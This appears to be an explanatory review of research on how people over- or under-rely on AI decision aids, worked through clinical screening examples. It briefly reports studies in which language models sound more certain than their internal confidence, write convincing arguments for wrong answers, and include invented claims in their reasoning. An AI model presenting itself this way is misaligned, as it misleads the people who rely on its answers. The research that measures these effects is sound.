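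Experiments that compare people's behaviour with the best use of the advice give direct evidence of under-reliance. The ChatBench participants, for example, gave an AI about a quarter of the weight that an ideal reasoner would have given it. Rosbach and colleagues also thought their pathologists seemed reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first assessments, whether or not the AI was right. The same group of experts can therefore rely on an AI too much for some images and too little for others.

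### Expertise, difficulty, stakes and accountability

In 1992 Lee and Moray described how people rely on a machine when they trust it more than their own judgement. Expertise raises self-confidence and so tends to reduce reliance. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation of breast imaging, the odds of automation bias were about one eleventh as high among residents at the higher level of training as among residents at the lower level. However, only 20 residents took part, and they read descriptions of scans instead of the scans themselves.

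*Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) notes that algorithm aversion is often stronger among experts. Their lower reliance protects them only when the machine is wrong. A senior radiologist, for example, may reject more of a machine's incorrect flags than a junior colleague does, but also more of its correct ones.

When a scan is hard to read, the clinician is less sure of her own judgment and has more trouble checking the tool's output, so she is more likely to defer to it. This works well if the tool is good at the cases she finds hard. But dense breast tissue, for example, can make a tumour hard for both the clinician and the tool to detect, and she may then rely on the tool most where it is weakest.

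The effect of high stakes is less clear. By comparing the experiments of Dietvorst and Logg, *Who's Sense is This?* (2026) infers that people avoid algorithms when a bad decision would have serious consequences, as in university admissions, and welcome them for trivial decisions, such as predicting which songs will be popular. The experiments also differed in other ways, so this is more a hypothesis than a finding. An experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, which *Beyond the Steeper Curve* also describes, suggests the opposite. In risky decisions, merely knowing that advice came from an AI could make people over-rely on it, even when it conflicted with other information or their own interests. In Marcoccia's experiments, people followed bad advice less when they were paid for accuracy. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, however, wrong advice still reduced accuracy even when people were paid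 for right answers and given feedback after each answer.

Doctors may be more careful with real patients than with test questions. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomized trial published in 2026, examined whether a chatbot's assessments left traces in doctors' notes. A program did little better than chance at telling notes written with the chatbot's help from notes written without it. The researchers take this as evidence that doctors didn't simply copy the chatbot. The result doesn't show that doctors used the chatbot well, because the notes would also look alike if they had ignored good suggestions or if its suggestions had mostly matched what they already thought.

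Accountability can reduce automation bias. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which people followed fewer wrong recommendations when they were held responsible for the accuracy of their decisions. But people try to avoid the particular mistakes they expect to answer for. If a hospital investigates every missed cancer and never reviews unnecessary recalls, a clinician has good reason to recall all 107 flagged women, whatever she sees on the scans. If the hospital blames her personally whenever she makes a mistake by following the tool, she may prefer to ignore the tool.

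## Showing how confident the machine is

A screening tool can attach a confidence score to each scan. Designers choose how to display that score, the clinician forms her own estimate from what she sees, and she acts on that estimate rather than on the score itself. Information can get lost at each step.

Suppose the tool gives a scan a score of 0.40, but only 12 in 100 past scans with that score showed cancer. Displaying the score as a 40 per cent chance of cancer would mislead the clinician, however carefully she read it. Designers can correct scores against past results, which would change this one to 12 per cent. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the clinician should recall any woman whose chance of cancer is above 10 per cent, including this one. But suppose the screen shows every score between 5 and 20 per cent as an amber light labelled "possibly suspicious". If the clinician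 takes this to mean about one chance in twenty, she will send the woman home.

People may not notice when an AI's confidence score doesn't match its accuracy. In an experiment from *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), participants were largely unaware of the mismatch. They relied too much on an overconfident AI and too little on an underconfident one.

A confidence score may not improve a joint decision, even if it is correct and everyone understands it. In 2020 Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy found that confidence scores changed how much people trusted an AI's predictions, but didn't reliably make the joint decisions more accurate. When the score shows that the machine is unsure, the decision improves only if the person can find a better answer another way.

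### One probability in six formats

The scan with a 12 per cent chance of cancer could appear on the clinician's screen in several ways.

| Format | What the clinician sees | What she can't tell from it |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 12 per cent | Which group of women the figure describes |
| Natural frequency | Of 100 women with this score, 12 had cancer | Whether this woman resembles them |
| Verbal hedge | Possibly cancer | Whether "possibly" means 5 per cent or 40 |
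| Colour | Amber | Whether the chance is 6 per cent or 19 |
| Range | 8 to 17 per cent | Which value in the range is most likely |
| Prediction set | Cyst or benign lump | That there is a 12 per cent chance of cancer |

In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026) note that users often prefer numerical probabilities because they seem precise. But people can easily mistake what a percentage refers to. The example tool detects 80 per cent of cancers, and a clinician who sees "80 per cent" beside a flag may think the woman has an 80 per cent chance of cancer. Given only the flag, the woman's actual chance is about 7.5 per cent.

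A *natural frequency* states the same information in counts of people, here eight cancers among 107 flagged women. The clinician can see the chance of cancer without combining three percentages. The counts are only as accurate as the records they come from, which may describe a different clinic's patients.

A range can show two kinds of uncertainty. For tomorrow's earnings, it shows how much the outcome varies from day to day. For a chance of cancer, it usually shows how unsure the designers are about the probability, perhaps because they have few past scans with that score. If the clinician must decide now and the best estimate is 12 per cent, she should recall the woman, even though the range extends below the 10 per cent threshold for recall. The width of the range matters when the clinician can get more information first, for instance from an ultrasound scan.

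### Working out a prediction set

A *prediction set* is a short list of answers built to contain the right one at a stated rate. For a yes-or-no question, the list can only be "cancer", "healthy" or both, and "both" tells the clinician very little. Prediction sets are more useful when there are several possible answers, such as when a tool suggests what a spot on a scan might be.

The standard method, conformal prediction, starts with past cases whose diagnosis the hospital has verified. For each case, the designers take the probability that the tool gave to the correct diagnosis and subtract it from 1. A large result means that the tool did badly. With 99 past cases and a target rate of 90 per cent, they sort the results from smallest to largest and take the one in position

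(99 + 1) × 0.90 = 90

Suppose the 90th result is 0.85. The prediction set then contains every diagnosis to which the tool gives a probability of at least 1 − 0.85, or 15 per cent. For the scan in the table, the tool gives 55 per cent to a cyst, 27 to a benign lump, 12 to cancer and 6 to a scar, so the set is "cyst or benign lump". On a clearer scan, where the tool gives 93 per cent to a cyst, the set contains only "cyst". The clinician can therefore take a larger set as a sign that the tool is less sure.

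If new cases resemble the old ones, the sets will contain the right diagnosis at least 90 per cent of the time on average. This holds even if the tool's probabilities are badly calibrated, though the sets will then be longer. But because the rate is averaged over all cases, a tool could leave cancer out of every set and still reach 90 per cent if one spot in ten is cancer.

The set for this scan shows the same problem. It leaves out cancer because the tool gives it a probability of 12 per cent, below the 15 per cent cut-off, although the clinic should recall women above 10 per cent. The cut-off is based on how often the tool is wrong and doesn't account for the harm each mistake does. Designers can reduce the danger by setting a separate cut-off for cancer. For example, with 99 verified cancers and a target rate of 98 per cent, they would use the 98th result. If that is 0.96, the tool lists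 cancer whenever its probability is at least 4 per cent, so this set becomes "cyst, benign lump or cancer". The tool would also list cancer for more women who don't have it.

A program can also forbid any diagnosis outside the set. This stops the clinician from choosing a diagnosis it rates as very unlikely, but she then can't be right more often than the sets contain the correct diagnosis.

### What readers learn from a language model's wording

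A language model usually gives its answer in prose, without a confidence score. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of the model's internal confidence readers can recover from that prose. They ran experiments with 301 people and three models, GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a small version of GPT-4o. For multiple-choice questions, they recorded the probability that the model gave to each answer letter. For short trivia questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and recorded the probability of "true". Participants saw only the model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

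When the researchers paired right answers with wrong ones, the models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer in 75 to 78 per cent of pairs. The participants' estimates were higher for the right answer in only about 59 to 60 per cent. Most of the information in the internal probabilities about which answers to believe was missing from the explanations, or the participants failed to pick it up.

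Participants also overestimated how accurate the models were, especially on the multiple-choice questions. The researchers had chosen questions from across the range of the models' internal confidence, and the models got only 50 to 63 per cent of them right. Someone who expected a model to do as well as it does on ordinary questions would therefore have overestimated its accuracy. The choice of questions doesn't as easily explain why the models and the participants differed in how well they told right answers from wrong ones, because both judged the same answers.

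In a second round of experiments, the researchers told the models to say they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and varied the length of the explanation. Typical long explanations ran from 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones from 24 to 34. Participants were more confident in an answer when its wording expressed more certainty. They were also more confident when the explanation was long, but no better at telling right answers from wrong.

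Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, for example "not sure" where the probability was low. In these cases participants' estimates were closer to the models' true accuracy, and participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This only simulated a model that always matches its wording to its confidence, because each participant saw a mixture of matched and unmatched wording. Such a model might work better, since people could learn what its phrases meant.

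The matched wording didn't improve people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions. Participants chose the model's answer 82 per cent of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model would have been right 39 per cent of the time. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know enough to replace it. A clinician who sees that a tool is unsure can examine the scan again or ask a colleague, so hedging may help her more than it helped these participants, but the experiment didn't test this.

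Steyvers and colleagues offer two possible reasons why models sound surer than their internal probabilities justify. One is that developers train models on people's preferences, and people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations. The other is that once a model has produced an answer, the most likely continuation may be text that supports it. The three models they tested are old, so the size of the gap may have changed. The effect of length seems more likely to persist, since it comes from how people read.

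More recent work suggests that where a designer shows the model's uncertainty also matters. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared uncertainty cues at different levels of detail. They found that the level of detail changed how people used and verified the model's answers, and describe a shift towards relying on the model and its cues.

Benk and Sokol cite another 2026 study, *More Is Not Better*, in which Victor Ojewale and colleagues examine visual uncertainty cues in personal, legal, medical and scientific decisions with language models. Ojewale's team describes the calibration of trust as fragile.

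### Ranges and hedges over a week of work

Most experiments on confidence displays last less than an hour and have low stakes. In *Missing Pieces*, Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024) studied people whose income depended on the outcome. They gave 51 gig drivers for apps such as Uber and DoorDash a tool that recommended working hours and estimated earnings. The drivers, who worked in Los Angeles, New York, Chicago and Houston, used the tool for seven days within a two-week period and were free to ignore the recommended hours.

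Chen and colleagues divided the drivers among four displays, about 13 to each. One showed average earnings for the week and for each hour. Another replaced the weekly figure with daily ones. A third added a pessimistic and an optimistic figure, which excluded the worst and best tenths of past earnings. The fourth showed the same ranges but replaced "it is estimated that you will earn" with what "a driver following this schedule will earn" on average.

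The researchers expected ranges to lower trust by making the tool's errors more visible, but drivers who saw ranges trusted it more. One explanation is that a bad day within the range doesn't look like a mistake. Daily figures and hedged wording made drivers more willing to rely on the tool even when their trust was low. But the hedged version also replaced a prediction about "you" with one about an average driver, so the study can't separate the effect of the hedge from that of the less personal wording.

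Drivers' trust also varied with how their earnings compared with the estimate. Drivers said their earnings roughly matched the estimate on 49 per cent of their days with the tool, exceeded it on 23 per cent and fell short on 28 per cent. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated trust at about 3.7 on a five-point scale when earnings seemed at least as high as the estimate, and about 3.2 when they seemed lower. Trust also tended to rise from day to day, and rose faster when earnings had fallen short. This may be partly because the most disappointed drivers dropped out, as only 33 of the 51 completed all seven days.

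The groups were small, and the study measured willingness to keep using the tool. A driver counted as relying on it if she didn't ask to use it less and completed the next day's survey. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether drivers relied on the tool appropriately.

### When accurate scores don't fit the clinician's own judgement

Vodrahalli and colleagues found that people sometimes decide better with uncalibrated scores than with calibrated ones. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez offer an explanation in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023). They assume that a rational person never becomes less willing to act because her own suspicion or the machine's score rises. They prove that in some situations nobody who decides this way can make the best decisions, even if the machine's scores are perfectly calibrated and the person's own suspicion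 is a reasonable guide.

Suppose the tool flags 800 women, 60 of whom have cancer, and shows a score of 5 or 15 per cent for each. Before seeing the score, the clinician decides whether the scan looks suspicious.

| Women with cancer | Tool shows 5 per cent | Tool shows 15 per cent | Both scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not suspicious to the clinician | 2 of 400 (0.5%) | 22 of 100 (22%) | 24 of 500 (4.8%) |
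| Suspicious to the clinician | 28 of 200 (14%) | 8 of 100 (8%) | 36 of 300 (12%) |
| All women | 30 of 600 (5%) | 30 of 200 (15%) | 60 of 800 (7.5%) |

The tool's scores are exactly right on average, and the scans that worry the clinician show cancer more often. But when the tool flags a scan that also worries the clinician, the chance of cancer is only 8 per cent. This could happen if both mistake old surgical scars for tumours, while each also finds some real tumours that the other misses.

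With a threshold of 10 per cent, the clinician should recall the women that only she or only the tool flags, and not those that both flag. If a miss counts as nine units of harm and a false alarm as one, this rule results in 340 units of harm. It is counterintuitive because, when the clinician has already flagged a woman, a higher score from the tool can cancel the recall. The best rule that avoids this oddity is to recall every woman flagged by either or both, which results in 360 units. Using the tool's score alone would result in 440.

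Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call scores *human-aligned* if the chance of the outcome never falls when the person's confidence, the machine's confidence or both go up. With such scores, a rule that is sensible in this way can also be the best one. Designers can align scores by correcting them separately for each level of the person's confidence. In the example, the tool would show 0.5, 22, 14 or 8 per cent, depending on what the clinician thought, and she could recall every woman above 10 per cent. The tool would need her first impression as an input before showing its score, so the workflow would have to be human-first.

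*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) tested the idea in a card game with 703 people. In each of 24 rounds, participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card picked at random from the pile was red or black. They then saw an AI's confidence that the card was red and could change their guess. In three groups the AI was perfectly calibrated, and the researchers varied alignment by controlling which cards people saw. The worst-aligned group tended to see too many black cards when red was more likely than the AI's score suggested, and too many red cards when red was less likely.

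People in the two better-aligned groups were at least 15 percentage points more likely to correct a first guess that was not the best one. But the groups differed both in the cards they saw and in how well the AI's scores fitted their judgement. A fourth group gives a fairer test of what a designer could change, because it saw the same misleading cards as the worst-aligned group, but the researchers had corrected the AI's scores with data from 302 other players. The correction reduced the largest alignment error from 0.20 to 0.12, but people made the best final guess only about two percentage points more often. The researchers expect larger gains from finer corrections or more data.

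Alignment may also make a machine easier to learn from. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) compares how much a decision-maker loses while learning when to act, with and without alignment. Suppose the clinician has four levels of suspicion and the tool can show 100 scores. Without alignment, she may need to learn what to do for each of the 400 combinations. With perfect alignment, she needs to learn only four cut-offs, one for each level of suspicion, and recalls a woman when the score is above the cut-off for that level.

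If *H* is the number of levels of human confidence, *B* the number of machine scores and *T* the number of decisions, the total loss during learning grows, in the hardest cases, at least as fast as

√(H × B × T)

With perfect alignment, the researchers' learning method keeps the growth to at most

√(H × T × log T)

The number of possible scores no longer matters. When Corvelo Benz and colleagues ran the method on data from two earlier experiments, it could do better than a method that didn't assume alignment, even where the scores were only partly aligned. The learner was an algorithm, so these results don't show how quickly people would learn.

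The mathematics also assumes that the decision-maker finds out the truth after every case, whatever she decided. A doctor who starts antibiotics before the laboratory results arrive gets this feedback. A screening clinician gets much less, because she seldom learns the truth about the women she doesn't recall. She would probably learn more about what a score of 12 per cent means from the hospital's follow-up records than from her own experience.

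## Explanations, the order of advice, and steps that make people think first

A confidence score gives a clinician the tool's estimate of how likely its answer is to be right, but nothing to examine if she doubts that answer. An explanation can give her something to examine. Designers can also choose when the advice appears and how much work she must do before accepting it. They hope these changes will help her reject wrong advice, but many only make people accept more or less advice overall, whether it is right or wrong.

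### Four kinds of explanation and one test

A *feature explanation* shows which parts of the input counted most towards the answer. A screening tool might outline a spot, or list "irregular edge" and "age" with a weight beside each. An explanation by *similar cases* shows past scans that resemble the current one, with their diagnoses, so the clinician can judge for herself how similar they are. A *written rationale* is a prose argument for the answer. A tool can also set out the evidence for and against each possible answer, which takes longer to read but keeps the reader aware of the alternatives.

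Any of these might help the clinician spot a wrong answer, or might only make every answer more convincing. You can't always tell from average accuracy which has happened. Suppose a tool advises her on 100 yes-or-no cases and is right in 80.

| | Right advice followed (of 80) | Wrong advice followed (of 20) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 56 | 10 | 66 |
| Explanation that only persuades | 72 | 14 | 78 |
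| Explanation that exposes mistakes | 56 | 4 | 72 |
| Always following the tool | 80 | 20 | 80 |

The persuasive explanation brings the larger gain because the tool is usually right and the clinician follows it more often. But she is no better at telling good advice from bad, and she would do even better if she followed the tool every time without reading the explanation.

This problem affected much of the early research. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reviewed studies in which explanations had made people more accurate, and found none in which the people and the AI together beat the AI alone.

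Bansal and colleagues therefore gave 1,626 people an AI about as accurate as they were. People judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, and answered the law-school questions that Guo's team later reanalysed. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words for the reviews and a short written argument for the law-school questions. On the beer reviews, people were right 82 per cent of the time alone, 89 per cent with the answer and confidence, and 88 per cent with highlights as well. Adding explanations brought no clear gain on any of the three tasks.

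On the beer reviews and law-school questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, people who saw the same kind of explanation did slightly better when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on the book reviews without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that they learned to rely on the AI less.

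The written arguments show how a rationale can fail the test. One of the researchers wrote an argument for every wrong option, in the same tone and at about the same length as the argument for the right one. To find the flaw, a reader had to work through the logic of the question, which was the original task. A language model can write a convincing argument for almost any answer, so a convincing rationale is weak evidence that the answer is right.

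A 2026 experiment traced how explanations can both help and mislead. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues had 200 people classify prices with an AI's help and varied whether they saw feature explanations. People who found the system more transparent were less likely to abandon a right first answer for a wrong AI answer. But they also trusted the AI's competence more and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both beliefs were associated with more of these mistakes. The researchers found no comparable effects on how often right advice corrected a wrong first answer. They varied the explanations but only measured the beliefs, so the evidence that trust and responsibility affected the mistakes is weaker than if they had varied those too.

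### When checking is cheaper than doing the task again

Explanations are more likely to help if they make checking an answer easier than finding it. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) draw on earlier work to argue that the best aids help people verify advice, even if they don't show how the machine works, and that people ignore an explanation that is harder to follow than the task.

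A quoted source is a good example of an explanation that makes an answer faster to check. A clinician asks a program when a patient should come back for follow-up, and it quotes the hospital's guideline with a link to the page. Finding the passage herself would take ten minutes, while opening the link takes one. If she asks 20 such questions, looking everything up herself would take 200 minutes. If the program gets two wrong, opening every link and looking up those two answers takes 40. She saves 160 minutes and still catches both mistakes, provided that the linked pages reveal them. A genuine quotation can still mislead her if the guideline is out of date or the next paragraph makes an exception for patients like this one.

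Feature weights usually make worse explanations. Suppose the tool flags a scan for possible cancer and gives a weight of 0.4 to an irregular edge, 0.3 to density and 0.1 to age. These weights measure how much each feature affected the tool's score. The clinician still has to read the scan to find out whether the edge is irregular and whether it suggests cancer. If reading the scan takes her a minute and reading the list takes 15 seconds, checking the advice takes 15 seconds longer than reading the scan without the tool.

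The weights can still make some mistakes easy to spot. If the largest weight is on a label that the X-ray machine printed in the corner, she knows at once that something is wrong. Highlights can also save reading time, but they can lead readers to miss text that isn't highlighted. In one of Bansal's examples, a review opened with praise and ended with criticism. A reader who saw only the opening highlighted could easily stop there and accept the AI's wrong answer.

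People differ in how they check when they have a choice. In *Keeping Agents Honest*, Asisof, Sou and Nißen (2026) compared people who verified an AI agent through its own explanations with people who checked its information sources. Those who used the explanations found the process smoother but reported less trust and reliance. These results are self-reported, and higher trust after checking a source is useful only if the source was good. Asisof and colleagues also stress that users need some basic expertise to verify an agent efficiently. This makes sense, since a guideline is little help to someone who can't tell which exception applies.

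### Advice before, with or after the person's own judgement

When the tool's answer comes first, the clinician can go straight to the spot it marked, but the answer can also bias her own. When the answer appears beside the scan, she may form her own view or simply adopt the tool's. When it comes after she has given her own answer, any disagreement gives her a reason to look again, but she may want to defend what she first said.

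A tool can instead wait until the clinician asks for advice. This saves her from interruptions, but people tend to ask when they feel unsure, and a clinician who has confidently overlooked a tumour has no reason to ask. The German alerts avoid this problem by appearing without a request, and are a rare example of advice after judgement in ordinary medical practice. But because every alert arrived at the same point, the study can't show how much the timing contributed.

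The same issue arises with second opinions. A colleague who knows that the tool flagged a doubtful scan may look for a reason to agree, so she should read it without hearing the earlier verdicts if her opinion is to be independent evidence. A clinic needn't ask for a second opinion on every scan. In the earlier example of two equally good judges, a third reader adds as much by reading only the 32 scans in 100 on which they disagree as by reading all 100, because her vote can't change the majority where they agree.

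### Steps that interrupt a quick answer

*Cognitive forcing* means interrupting a quick answer at the moment of decision with a step that pushes the person to think. Doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for this purpose. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such steps with 199 people recruited online.

Participants looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was low in them. A simulated AI suggested what to replace and explained how much each substitute would reduce the carbohydrates. In a quarter of the questions, it missed the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else. Some participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately. The others either had to answer first and could then revise, had to wait 30 seconds, or had to click a button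 if they wanted to see the suggestion. The button was partly meant to avoid the resistance that unrequested advice can provoke when it contradicts someone's first idea.

When the AI was wrong, people who immediately saw its suggestion chose the wrong ingredient it suggested 64 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for people who faced a forcing step. With a forcing step, the share who found the right ingredient rose from 8 to 27 per cent. People working without AI found it 49 per cent of the time, so forcing undid less than half of the harm. The three forcing steps didn't differ clearly.

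Across all questions, however, people found the right ingredient 57 per cent of the time with forcing and 56 per cent without it. With a quarter of the suggestions wrong, these averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy from about 72 to 67 per cent when the AI was right. Forcing therefore seems to have made people reject some good advice too. If those rates held elsewhere, forcing would have no overall effect on accuracy when about one suggestion in five was wrong. With an AI that was wrong one time in ten, it would lower accuracy by two or three points. These figures are rough because they come from rounded averages, but they suggest that forcing could help with a poor tool and do harm with a better one.

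The steps also make systems less popular with users. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, and people who liked and trusted a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. A hospital that chose its software based on staff preference could therefore easily pick the version that misleads staff most.

The benefits also differed between people. Buçinca and colleagues measured how much people enjoy hard thinking, a trait linked to less cognitive surrender in Shaw and Nave's experiments. When the AI was wrong, people high in this trait identified both the right ingredient and the best substitute 11 per cent of the time with forcing and 2 per cent without. For the others, the rise from 3 per cent without forcing to 6 per cent with it was too small to be clear, although they too became better at finding the right ingredient.

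In the screening clinic, a 30-second delay on each of the 107 flags would add almost an hour, and the same delay on each of the 1,000 scans would add more than eight hours. A clinic would do better to put the delay where a hasty decision is likely to do harm, such as when a clinician is about to dismiss a flag.

### Answering first doesn't always help

In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) tested the answer-first step on its own with 300 people. Participants imagined working in a university support office and predicted whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out, using the students' grades, family background and unpaid fees. The simulated AI that advised them was wrong about four of the students. Some participants saw its prediction immediately, and others saw it only after giving their own answer. In each group, some also saw the three features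 that best supported the prediction.

Spillner and colleagues report that having people answer before seeing the advice increased over-reliance in their task. Explanations raised people's stated trust only when they answered first. A designer who tested explanations with only one order of advice could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about the other.

Earlier comparisons had been more favourable to having people answer before they see the AI's advice. Spillner and colleagues describe an experiment in which veterinary radiologists agreed with an AI less often when they had to answer first. This is useful evidence from professionals, but less agreement is an improvement only if the advice they rejected was wrong. In another experiment, people who answered first did better with the AI than people who saw its advice and an explanation straight away.

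The difference may be due to whether people could find the AI's mistake by thinking. In the meal task, someone who looked again might notice the rice that the AI had missed, but nobody can see from a student's grades that he will drop out next year. If this explanation is right, a pause helps mainly when the evidence of a mistake is in front of the person. Nobody has tested it directly, but it would help explain the mixed results of interventions in the review by Raees and Papangelis.

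### Warnings and unfinished answers from a language model

Bo and colleagues compared ways of making people more careful with a language model. They had 400 people answer two law-school questions and estimate the number of beans or sweets in two jars. Participants answered on their own, saw advice from GPT-4o and then answered again. The researchers supplied right and wrong advice equally often on the law-school questions.

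One group saw the plain advice, another saw it with a reminder to verify it, and a third saw it with the model's less certain words highlighted. A fourth group saw advice that argued for an answer without stating it, or that left out the last step of the calculation. The table shows what people did on the law-school questions when the advice differed from their first answer.

| Form of advice | Right advice followed (%) | Wrong advice rejected (%) | Sum |
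|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66 | 44 | 110 |
| With a reminder to verify | 71 | 56 | 127 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52 | 62 | 114 |
| With the answer left unstated | 58 | 63 | 121 |

People who switch at random would score about 100 in the last column. The reminder did best, and only its improvement in appropriate reliance was statistically clear. But Bo and colleagues made 12 comparisons of this kind across the two tasks, so one result that passes the usual threshold could easily be luck. Accuracy on the law-school questions didn't differ clearly between the groups. Across all the groups, people went from 36 per cent right to 46 per cent. They would have reached 62 per cent if they had always chosen the right source.

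In the jar task, no form of advice clearly improved appropriate reliance. Leaving out the last step had the strongest effect. When any move towards the advice counted as reliance, people followed good advice 67 per cent of the time instead of 91, and rejected bad advice 43 per cent of the time instead of 15. Some of them probably didn't think the sum was worth doing. Relative to the time they took over their first answer, this group also spent nearly twice as long on the advice as the group with plain advice.

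The extra time didn't reliably lead to better decisions, since the reminder took hardly any longer than plain advice. Participants rated all three altered forms as less helpful than the plain one. On the law-school questions, participants' confidence rose more after they wrongly followed or rejected the advice than after they decided correctly, so they were unlikely to notice their mistakes.

Bo and colleagues point out that a reminder may lose its effect over time. Their participants saw it only four times. A clinician who saw the same sentence under every answer for a month would probably stop reading it. Showing it only where the model often makes mistakes might keep it useful for longer.

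### More steps to inspect

*Agentic* AI plans and carries out several steps itself, such as looking up evidence, before it answers. If it shows those steps, users can check more of its work, but they also have more to read.

*Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) compares how physicians responded to agentic and non-agentic versions of OpenAI's o3 model. The reported over-reliance rate was 23.9 per cent with the agentic version and 27.4 per cent with the non-agentic one. Physicians rejected correct advice 4.6 per cent of the time with the agentic version and 52.9 per cent of the time with the other, although these rates rest on only five and 37 cases. Most of the improvement therefore came from physicians accepting good advice.

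The physicians seem to have judged answers partly by the reasoning behind them. In 50 cases they rejected the agentic version's reasoning because it was circular or contained invented claims, and in 49 of those they rejected its final answer too. This habit is sensible if bad reasoning usually leads to bad answers, but it doesn't protect against a wrong answer with a convincing argument. The two versions also gave different advice, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of showing more steps. The study measured reliance by how physicians ranked the outputs, which may differ from how they would treat a patient.

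Villavicencio and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which showing users a language model's multi-step workflow made them more critical but also overloaded them, and the human-machine teams did no better. Research on agents still tends to judge success by older measures, mainly calibrated trust and appropriate reliance. Benk and Sokol cite several studies that judge AI assistance this way, including a 2026 study by Möhle and colleagues on how agentic support influences trust calibration.

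### Weighing hypotheses instead of recommending one

Tim Miller proposed a larger change, which he called *evaluative AI*, in *Explainable AI is dead, long live explainable AI!* (2023). The person considers several hypotheses, and the machine supplies evidence for and against each instead of recommending an answer and defending it.

A clinician looking at a spot on a scan might ask the tool about two possibilities, a cyst and cancer. The tool could reply that the spot's smooth edge is six times as common in cysts as in cancers. Suppose the tool's odds, including this evidence, are 55 to 12 in favour of a cyst, or about 4.6 to 1. If she decides the image is too blurred to judge the edge, she can divide by six, which lowers the odds to about 0.8 to 1 and makes cancer the more likely of the two. The tool's reply lets her see which observation the conclusion depends on and check it without redoing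 the whole diagnosis.

This is a step towards what Benk and Sokol want from AI, which is help with goals, options and strategies. A person who can only accept or reject one recommendation may never notice that an option is missing.

Miller's design also has risks. The clinician might ask only about the diagnosis she already favours, and if it is wrong, a tool that answers only her questions would reinforce her mistake. The design also requires more reading, which may be worthwhile for a few doubtful scans but not for 1,000 routine ones. And if the tool presents a tidy case for every hypothesis without showing how much each piece of evidence counts, she is in the position Bansal's participants would have been in if every option had come with an equally polished argument.

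Existing experiments test only parts of the proposal. In a pilot study, Bansal and colleagues showed some people evidence for the AI's top two answers. Compared with evidence for one answer, this misled people less when the AI was wrong but also helped them less when it was right. The researchers then showed evidence for the second answer only when the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as intended, but their overall accuracy didn't clearly improve. People may have learned to doubt the AI without being able to find the right answer themselves.

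In all of these conditions, the AI still recommended an answer. Bo's unfinished answers came closer to Miller's idea in one respect, because people had to work out the conclusion, but the advice still supported only one. A direct test of Miller's idea would give some clinicians a recommendation with reasons and others the same evidence arranged by hypothesis, with no recommendation. It would also need to measure the time each group took and include cases where nobody had thought to ask about the right diagnosis.

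## Bias in the data that machines and people learn from

When a screening tool reports that a smooth edge is six times as common in cysts as in cancers, the figure comes from past patients whom a hospital examined, tested and recorded. If the women now in the clinic differ from those patients, the figure may be wrong for them even though nobody miscounted. The clinician's experience has the same weakness, since she has seen only certain patients and learned the outcomes for only some of them.

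Information can get lost or altered at several points before a decision is made. Some women never come to cancer screening. Of those who do, only a few have the biopsy that shows whether they have the disease. A hospital may record something easier to count than the disease, such as its own recall decisions. Once a tool is in use, its advice affects whom the clinic tests, and so what people and later versions of the tool can learn.

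### Missing people, and what weighting can repair

*Selection bias* is the error that results when the recorded cases differ systematically from the cases one wants to know about. Suppose half of the women in a region have dense breasts, but only 20 in 100 scans in a test set come from such women, because the hospital that supplied it mostly screened older women. The tool is wrong on 5 per cent of ordinary scans and 20 per cent of dense ones. Its error rates in the test set and in the region are

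test set: 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 20 = 8 per cent

region: 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 20 = 12.5 per cent

A clinic that bought the tool on the strength of the test would see about 56 per cent more mistakes than it expected. *Reweighting* corrects the figure by multiplying each case by its group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. Ordinary scans get a weight of 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 0.625, and dense ones get 0.5 ÷ 0.2, or 2.5:

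0.8 × 0.625 × 5 + 0.2 × 2.5 × 20 = 12.5 per cent

With weighting, each dense scan counts four times as much as an ordinary one, so a few unrepresentative scans in the small group can shift the result. With 1,000 test scans, the weighted figure has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, compared with 1.0 for a test set with 500 scans of each kind. Designers can also apply these weights when they train a tool, which is one of several ways to correct the model itself.

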